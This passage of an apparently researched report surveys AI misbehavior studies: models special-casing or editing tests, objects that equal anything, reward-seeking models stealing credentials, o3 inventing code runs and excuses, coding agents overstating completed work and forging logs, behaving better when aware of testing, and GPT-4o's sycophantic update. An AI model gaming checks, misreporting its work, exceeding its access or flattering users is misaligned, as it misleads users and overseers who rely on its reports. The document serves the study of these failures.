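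METR also looked for cheating differently in the two sets. On RE-Bench, its staff read every run in the three groups of tasks where unusually high scores had revealed hacks. On HCAST, they used another model as a monitor to flag suspicious runs and reviewed only those. The closer search on RE-Bench would inflate the ratio, but probably not by much. For it to explain the whole difference between the two sets, the monitor would have had to miss about 98% of the hacks on HCAST. When METR tried both methods on an older Claude model, the monitor caught four of the five hacks that either method found.

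The examples also meet the criterion for misalignment rather than lack of ability. After o3 had produced its plan for the graphics-chip task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks it reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted, so there isn't evidence of knowing misconduct in every case. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

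METR tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating by adding different ones to a single task and running the model 20 times with each version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. None of the instructions had a clear effect in either direction, since the 70% and 95% results differ from the original by only two and three runs.

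### Tasks with no honest solution

Clever solutions can be hard to tell from cheating, so Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created tasks that models could not pass honestly. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected `f(2)` to equal 4 might now expect 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required both 4 and 5. The models were told to follow the specification, so any solution that passed had to be a cheat, and the pass rate measured how often the models cheated.

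GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in software projects with many files, but on only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which consists of smaller, self-contained problems. As with METR's comparison, the two groups differ in several ways. The models had tools and many files to work with in the SWE-bench tasks but no tools in the LiveCodeBench ones. All of these tasks were deliberately broken, so the figures don't estimate how often GPT-5 cheats its users.

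On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by special-casing, while Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite instructions not to. A plain special case didn't work on the conflicting tasks, because it can't return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Some models instead wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or functions that counted how often the tests had called them and changed their answer accordingly. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

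The instructions mattered much more than in METR's experiment, at least on small problems. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt cut the cheating rate from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 and from over 85% to 33% for o3. The loosest prompt told the models to follow the specification and pass all tests, which was impossible, so some of the cheating was arguably an attempt to obey. But a second prompt dropped the demand to pass all tests, and both models still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told them to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test. METR's prompts had forbidden cheating or asked for intended methods without offering such an alternative, which may explain why they had so little effect.

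Letting models flag a task for human attention and end the session also reduced cheating on the larger tasks. When Zhong and colleagues added this option to conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The wording of the prompt made less difference than on the small problems. GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one.

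Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that decline and stopped models from rewriting them, but models can still read a test and write a special case for it.

The results give some support to Anthropic's observation that models cheat after failing. Letting models submit several times, with feedback about failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. The increase is fairly small, so repeated failure seems to make cheating more likely but doesn't seem necessary for it.

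### Reductions in later Claude models

Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. Anthropic has also reported improvements in its own tests, but it has used several measures over the years, and they can't be combined into one trend. The changelog of the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shows that Anthropic corrected its results for "Claude Code Impossible Tasks" in September 2025, a little over three months after the card came out.

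Anthropic measured how often some of its 2026 models tried to cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution, both with an ordinary prompt and with one that discouraged hacking. The figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and from an article about Claude Opus 4.7 on the technology site All Things How.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against hacking |
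|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The models had improved mainly at following the instruction not to cheat. Without it, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit 40 attempts each. If so, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts and could easily be chance, while the drop from 37.5% to 12.5% would be harder to explain by chance.

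Telling a model not to hack doesn't always reduce hacking. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, Opus 4.6 hacked 24.0% of the time with a neutral prompt and 31.6% with a prompt that discouraged hacking. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% with the neutral prompt to 3.8% with the discouraging one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, uses other measures. Anthropic found that the model successfully cheated in its reinforcement learning environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. The model used answers that had leaked into its coding environment, without telling the user, about as often as earlier models did, though significantly less often than Claude Opus 5.

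*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an independent test of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, on a set of honeypots, which are tasks that deliberately contain an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. Its rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and two environments accounted for nearly all the cheating. In those two, it also misdescribed its solutions by giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

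In one of the environments, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice called these quick experiments very tentative, but they suggest that the newest model may behave better on obvious tests than elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raised a related concern about Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, reviewers with access to the model's internals linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

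### Does the habit stay in coding?

Special-casing is mostly a problem for programmers if models do it only when tests are hard to pass, but a model that has learned from training to pursue high scores in general might also misbehave in very different work.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious requests, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, though the training had not directly rewarded any of these behaviors. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

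The researchers ran the same evaluations on the production version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found no such broad misalignment, although that model had learned to special-case tests during its own training. This is the most direct evidence that the habit did not spread to other behavior in a released model. The experimental models had learned about cheating in advance and practiced it in environments chosen because they allowed it, so they probably cheated far more consistently than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, the evaluations can't rule out misbehavior in situations they didn't include.

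Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked more directly for a general interest in reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two are swapped. The model is a reward-seeker to the extent that the copies' behavior differs in line with what the grader is said to reward.

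The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
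|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what appeared likely to score well, and a similar gap appeared in a second test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. This behavior extends well beyond writing special cases in code. Højmark and colleagues also reproduce a case in which a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, shown a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. They chose that example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

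A further experiment links this interest in reward to cheating on tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models with downloadable weights on programming tasks, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and their original versions invented documents about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether the grader preferred one way of building a list over another. Training that rewarded cheating increased the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

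All of these results come from models the public did not use. The o3 findings come from a single training run, and the upward trend was clear on some coding tests but mixed on others. The researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. They note that a model might reason about graders in agentic work but rely on what pleases users in ordinary chat.

An experiment with more training supports that distinction. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model stole credentials and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. The version they started from never made unauthorized attacks. Yet the trained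 model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

So the cheating had spread far beyond programming, but the presence of a score to win still triggered it. An ordinary evaluation without a score could easily have missed the problem, and the researchers warn that normal behavioral tests made the model look much safer than it was. They designed the experiment to show what could happen without Anthropic's usual precautions, and they don't claim that any released Claude model behaves this way.

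A milder version did occur while Anthropic was training Fable 5.1. Some computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related cheating then appeared in computer-use environments outside the training set. Anthropic did not report the cheating spreading to other kinds of tasks. It audited all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

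### How common it is in real work

The evidence suggests that models cheat mainly in specific conditions, which are somewhat broader than a failing unit test. Cheating is most likely when a model can see or guess how its work will be scored and an honest solution is hard or impossible, and it can then be systematic. The rate was below 1% in the other software tasks that METR tested, and there is little sign of cheating in conversations where nothing resembles a score.

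Writing code that must pass tests may be a small part of all chatbot traffic but a large part of a programmer's day. Developers commonly keep tests in the same project as the code, where a coding agent can read and edit them, and ask the agent to keep working until the tests pass. Some of those tests are wrong or out of date. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". *EvilGenie* reports explicit reward hacking by the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex, although on tasks built to allow it.

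None of this shows how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it "infrequently", and the company's testers had missed it. Users can miss it too, because code that special-cases the tests appears to work until someone runs it on a new input. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models that reviewed transcripts caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on small problems but only 42 to 65% on larger software projects, which more closely resemble professional work.

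A count of special cases would not include all the misbehavior that the same training might encourage. For example, a model can report unfinished work as complete in an ordinary chat, and an agent can work around an access restriction to finish its task, without either one touching a test. To measure special-casing, a company could sample real coding sessions, identify those where tests kept failing, and have reviewers compare the final code with what the user asked for. Reviewing sessions where the tests passed at once in the same way would give the ratio between the two rates of special-casing, which the staged experiments can only suggest.

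## Reasoning models that invent tool use and actions

When a chatbot says it ran a program or checked a source, the user often has no other evidence that it did. In April 2025, the AI research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had never taken and defended those claims at length when challenged. Users of the released model soon reported similar fabrications, and an OpenAI monitor later flagged about 5% of o3's responses in ChatGPT conversations as deceptive.

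### Transluce's tests

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Transluce reported that the model claimed to run code even though it had no tool for doing so. To study this, Transluce generated more than 1,000 conversations. People wrote the user's side of some, and AI investigators, which are models instructed to draw out a particular behavior, wrote the rest. Transluce analyzed the transcripts with Docent, its software for finding and counting patterns in large sets of conversations.

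In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed that it had run code on a computer outside ChatGPT, such as a laptop, and copied the result into its answer. In 352 transcripts, it gave detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. These counts don't measure how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, because the human testers and AI investigators were looking for it and often kept pressing o3 once it appeared.

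In one exchange, a user asked o3 for a random prime number, and it gave a long one. When the user asked how it knew the number was prime, o3 said it had run statistical tests that left practically no doubt. When the user pressed further, it named SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and printed what looked like the library's output, including running times. But o3 had not run any code, and the number was divisible by 3. When confronted with the error, o3 still did not admit this. It said it had miscopied the number because of a clipboard glitch, and that the real prime was lost because it had already closed the Python session.

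A colleague with a laptop could plausibly offer any of these excuses, but in this test o3 could only write text. It could have behaved better without any extra ability by saying that it had no way to run code.

Transluce found the same behavior in o1 and o3-mini, two earlier OpenAI reasoning models. False claims of having used a code tool were more common in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models, which answer without a long chain of thought. This comparison is more informative than the raw counts because the AI investigators tried to draw out the same behavior from each model.

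### Reports from ordinary users

The released o3 could search the web and run Python code, according to OpenAI's system card. *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collected complaints from the first days after its release. When one user was looking for a place to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café. Another user asked how likely alternate candidates were to receive a Fulbright grant. o3 said about a third eventually did, and listed private chats and in-person question sessions among its sources.

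Some fabrications were easier to miss. Peter Wildeford found that an email o3 had drafted for him claimed he had done something he had not. He counted three clear fabrications in about ten hours of use. A commenter who used o3 for literature reviews checked three figures against the papers it had linked, and none of the figures appeared in them. In that case o3 had a suitable tool and had apparently found relevant documents, but it misreported their contents.

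Like the Bing Chat screenshots, these complaints can't show how common the problem was. Mowshowitz had used o3 for most of his queries and believed it did not lie to him. Right after he published the post, o3 made up an answer to his question about summer camps.

### Possible causes

Transluce suggested several causes, and later experiments allow at least rough tests of them.

**Imitation of human text.** Language models learn from text by people who run programs and make phone calls. A model writing as a helpful assistant may add the details a person in that position would give. This explains well why o3 made up a laptop and a clipboard, but not why the reasoning models did this more than OpenAI's other models, which also learned from human text.

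**Rewards for answers that look complete.** During reinforcement learning, a grader may be unable to tell a check the model ran from one it made up. Even without an invented check, guessing can earn more reward than admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

o3's results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, fit this pattern. OpenAI reported that o3 was more accurate than o1 (59% against 47%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (33% against 16%), because it made more claims overall. OpenAI said that it needed more research to understand the cause.

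Halstead and Westover tested whether models are honest about their reasoning. They told models to work through a short program that factors 6,340,427, without skipping any steps, and then to state whether they had skipped any. This requires trying up to about 2,500 divisors, and the models usually took shortcuts. In about 150 runs per model, across five versions of the prompt, o1-preview admitted to skipping steps 60 times and falsely denied it 61 times. The later o1 admitted it 3 times and denied it 123 times.

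Halstead and Westover attribute the difference to a stage of reinforcement learning that o1 went through and o1-preview did not. In that stage, a reward model scored the answer without seeing the chain of thought, so a false account of the reasoning could go unpenalized. The two models may have differed in other ways too, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

**Training with tools, then use without them.** A model trained with a code tool may act as if it still has the tool when it doesn't. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of failure with requests that could be answered only with a particular tool, such as one for the current time in a certain town. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant one in the other, so it should always have said that it couldn't help. The researchers used two methods to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small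 open model, to use tools, one with a written reasoning step before each action and one without.

| Model | Invented or misused a tool, none available | Invented or misused a tool, irrelevant one available | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

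Training with tools but without the reasoning step made little difference. Reinforcement learning on math problems, which involved no tools, also increased the number of invented tools, so a switch from tools to no tools can't be the whole explanation. However, the model trained with reasoning improved much more at the training task, so the increase may partly reflect how much it learned rather than the reasoning itself. When no tools were available, turning on the reasoning mode of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, raised the rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four responses.

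A habit left over from training with tools would explain o3's behavior in Transluce's tests better than it explains the later complaints. OpenAI had trained o3 to use tools while reasoning, and Transluce tested it without a code tool. The invented phone calls in the later complaints are hard to explain this way because ChatGPT did not offer a telephone.

OpenAI's software removed the chain of thought from earlier turns before o3 wrote its next reply. When a user asked how o3 had found its prime number, the model's context included the number and its earlier claims but not the reasoning that had produced them, so it had to reconstruct an explanation. A false claim in the previous answer made a false explanation more likely.

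Transluce thought o3's loss of access to its earlier reasoning might be especially important. This explains the string of excuses well, but not the first false claim, which o3 made while its reasoning was still available. It also doesn't explain the results of Halstead and Westover, in which models skipped steps and denied it within a single reply. A model with no record of its earlier work could also say that it has none instead of inventing an account.

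The causes probably worked together. Rewards that failed to penalize invented work best explain how often the model made false claims. The content of those claims came from human text, and the missing reasoning made them harder to retract. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these effects in o3.

### Lying or improvising

Mowshowitz calls o3 a liar in the title of his post, and some readers disagreed. One commenter described o3 saying that it had spent a weekend reading documents when it had taken 36 seconds. The commenter argued that nobody would believe this, and that o3 had nothing to gain if they did, because users prefer fast answers. A person given the same task could have said it in good faith, so the commenter compared o3 to an actor filling in a character's background. This argument is harder to apply to the invented phone calls, since a user who believed them might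 trust the answer more.

Another commenter replied that they would expect this behavior from a model that had learned to exploit an automated grader. On this view, if descriptions of hard work had raised o3's scores in training, it would keep producing them whether or not they convinced the user.

Some chains of thought support the accusation that these models lie. In the clearest example from Halstead and Westover, who chose it because it was so blatant, o3-mini's reasoning summary appears to show the model acknowledging that it skipped steps and then deciding to tell the user that it had completed them. Mowshowitz quotes a user who gave o3 a hard puzzle and reported that its reasoning included an instruction to fabricate an answer to satisfy the user.

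OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports similar cases. A monitor searched 102,443 of o1's responses to synthetic prompts for signs of deception and flagged 180, about 0.17%. OpenAI classed 43 of these as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the chain of thought contained evidence that the model knew it was making something up. Most of the 43 occurred when a user asked for references that the model couldn't look up.

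Even these cases are open to interpretation. OpenAI had published an example in which a user asked o1-preview for more references about brownies. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses and should write plausible ones. In an online discussion titled *why is o1 so deceptive*, one participant pointed out that a link in the answer led to a real baking site's domain and that GPT-4o treated the full address as genuine, so o1-preview might also have believed the link was real. But the user had clearly asked for real references, and the model did not tell them it was guessing.

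A commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected more generally that a model may correctly answer whether it can make phone calls when asked, yet not use that knowledge while writing about a café. Saying that it knew the claim was false at that moment requires evidence about its internal state, which a chain of thought provides only in part.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy, whether a model's beliefs are correct, from honesty, whether its statements match those beliefs. By this standard, o3's claim about a laptop is dishonest if o3 consistently says under neutral questioning that it doesn't have one. The test wouldn't show whether o3 had planned to deceive anyone.

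"Lying" seems a fair word for the cases where the reasoning contains an admission of fabrication, but "improvising" better describes the weekend of reading. The distinction affects the remedy, because a model that has learned to fool its grader needs better grading, while one that confuses itself with a human assistant may need clearer training about what it is and what it can do.

### Deception measured in ChatGPT conversations

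OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) avoids most of this dispute by defining deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had finished tasks it hadn't, or invented past experiences.

To reduce this in GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required network access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, the web browser returned errors or the user asked about an image that wasn't there. OpenAI then compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on tests with similar obstacles.

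| Test | o3: deceptive responses | gpt-5-thinking: deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The large improvement supports the idea that rewards matter. It also weakens one conclusion of Yin and colleagues, who found that training their small model to invent fewer tools made it much less useful. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this as a trade-off with no known resolution. GPT-5 was both more capable than o3 and less deceptive on these tests, although OpenAI changed much more than one reward between the two models.

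OpenAI also measured deception in a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. A monitor that read the models' chains of thought flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal set of labeled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases (its recall). If both figures held for the ChatGPT conversations, the missed cases and false alarms would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%.

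But the monitor's precision depends on how common deception is in the conversations it is tested on. If deceptive conversations made up a much larger share of OpenAI's labeled set than of ordinary traffic, more of the flags in traffic would be false alarms and the true rates of deception would be lower. The monitor could also miss deception that left no sign in the chain of thought.

The figures, including the 4.8% of responses for o3, cover much more than invented tool use such as pretending to have run code or made a phone call. OpenAI said that some of the deception was relatively minor. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in only one category, in which it decided not to cite sources although the system prompt required citations. In many of those cases, there was nothing relevant to cite.

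### Whether the trigger is an impossible request

The staged tests suggest that obstacles strongly trigger deception. o3 was deceptive in 47 to 87% of responses when something essential was missing, compared with 4.8% of responses across ordinary conversations. If o3 deceived users only when it met such an obstacle, and at the same rates as in the tests, about 5 to 10% of its ordinary responses would have to involve one. That seems possible, since people often ask for sources or files that a model can't get.

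The same calculation works less well for GPT-5. Given its lower rates in the tests, blocked requests would have to make up about 12 to 23% of traffic, although OpenAI described the conversations for both models as representative of ordinary use. One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on obstacles like those in the tests, and it improved less on others. Some of the remaining deception may also have been unrelated to obstacles. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card reports that GPT-5.1 used a calculator tool to avoid providing citations.

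Evidence from coding agents also suggests that the trigger is broader than impossible requests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from randomly selected sessions with real developers and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent changed some code and said this would ensure that the missing database tables existed. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared because the new code discarded every database command.

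The 37% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 2.1%. A work report may contain many claims, and Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one unsupported claim, even if the agent had no reason to think the claim was false. Still, these agents were doing ordinary development work with working tools, and many had made real changes to the code.

Agents also misreport work they could have done but skipped. In the scenarios of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents' own records contradicted nine of their final reports on building and optimization tasks, all of which claimed that the work was complete. GPT-5.6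 Sol, for example, described the results of a program whose final version it had never run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

The trigger is therefore best described as a gap between what the model did and what it would report in a complete answer. A missing tool creates such a gap, which is why o3 failed so often in Transluce's conversations and OpenAI's tests. A skipped file or an unfinished check also creates one. The failure mostly occurs in these situations, but they arise in many kinds of work, so it can seem widespread to someone who uses an agent all day.

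Developers also have trouble recognizing these situations because the false report hides the difference between what the model said it did and what it actually did. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 53 incidents in which coding assistants forged evidence such as terminal logs, much as o3 had made up output from a program it never ran. Yang and colleagues found that when users noticed a false claim and objected, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

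## GPT-4o's sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, agreed with users' suspicions and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days and published two explanations.

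The previous version of the same model gave more balanced answers, so lack of ability doesn't explain the behavior. The behavior also went against OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

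### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

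By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. Its second explanation, on May 2, described the training and the failed checks in much more detail.

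### Replies that did more than flatter

Many of the widely shared replies were silly. One user asked in misspelled English for an IQ estimate and was told 130 to 145. But OpenAI acknowledged in its second explanation that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

In the most alarming example, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and left their family because the family had sent radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." According to VentureBeat (2025), an account critical of AI companies had written the message as an example, so no patient received this reply. But the message used no trick to bypass the model's safeguards, and a person with delusions could have written something similar.

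ChatGPT also supported users' anger and impulsive plans. Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a screenshot in which it praised a user for being angry at someone who had asked for directions. According to a second article by VentureBeat (2025), when another user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

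A Reddit user wrote that a friend had been asking ChatGPT about relationship problems. The user said ChatGPT had previously been fairly good at this, but now it told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. This case is closer to ordinary use than the invented messages are, although nobody has published the conversation.

As with Bing Chat, the screenshots can't show how often this happened. When an editor at The Verge entered the message about radio signals, ChatGPT gave a more measured reply, according to a copy of the article on techyes. The difference could have come from chance, information ChatGPT had stored about one of the users, or the change to the system prompt. Regenerating the reply many times from both accounts would have helped distinguish these causes, but only while the update was available.

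### How user ratings changed the reward

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to those OpenAI already combined in training. Such a signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to like agreement, so users may give a reply a thumbs-up because it tells them what they hoped to hear.

An invented example shows how adding a signal can change what the model learns. Suppose a user wants to quit their job tomorrow and spend their savings on a candle business, without testing whether anyone will buy the candles. The model writes a cautious answer that suggests selling a few candles first and a flattering one that calls the plan brilliant. The primary signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5, while the signal based on user ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9.

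If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

cautious: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

| Weight of user ratings | Cautious answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the ratings have a weight above 37.5%. The primary signal still scores the cautious answer higher by the same amount, but the ratings now outweigh it. Training then makes flattering answers more likely.

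OpenAI believes roughly this happened. It said that several changes in the update, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial on their own but may together have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the example, two new signals could each have a weight of 25% and prefer the flattering answer by the same margin. Adding either one alone would leave the cautious answer ahead, but adding both would make the flattering answer win.

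ChatGPT's memory, which draws on a person's earlier conversations, may also have made the problem worse. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory increased sycophancy, but had no evidence of a broad effect. One plausible reason is that the model can agree with someone more readily when it has information about their opinions.

The system prompt probably contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, and had then found an "antidote". The model's behavior improved overnight, which supports this, but OpenAI still replaced the model the next day. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said afterward that system prompts were too blunt for nuanced behavior such as disagreeing gracefully.

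Employees who examined the update told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's public account agrees, so user feedback is the best-supported cause. However, OpenAI described its assessment as preliminary and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback, the other training changes or the prompt.

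Researchers had warned about this kind of failure for years, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarizes some of their work. In 2021, the analyst Ajeya Cotra distinguished "sycophants", models that tell people what they want to hear, from models that perform well and models that only pretend to. A 2022 Anthropic study found that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not remove sycophancy and might encourage it. A 2023 Anthropic study found that assistants trained this way repeated mistakes users made and gave answers that matched users' beliefs. The April update therefore probably strengthened an existing tendency.

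### Why the checks missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as math, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

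The company also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their behavior with everyone else's. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

But the A/B tests were weak evidence that the update was good for users, because they used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and so shared a weakness with the new reward signal. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a test based on their ratings then makes the result look like an improvement. A larger A/B test would have had the same problem.

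Staff who tested the model by hand came closest to catching the fault. OpenAI said that some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. In the investigation, however, three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the second suggests that OpenAI had a clearer warning than its post implies. The company released the update because users in the A/B tests liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

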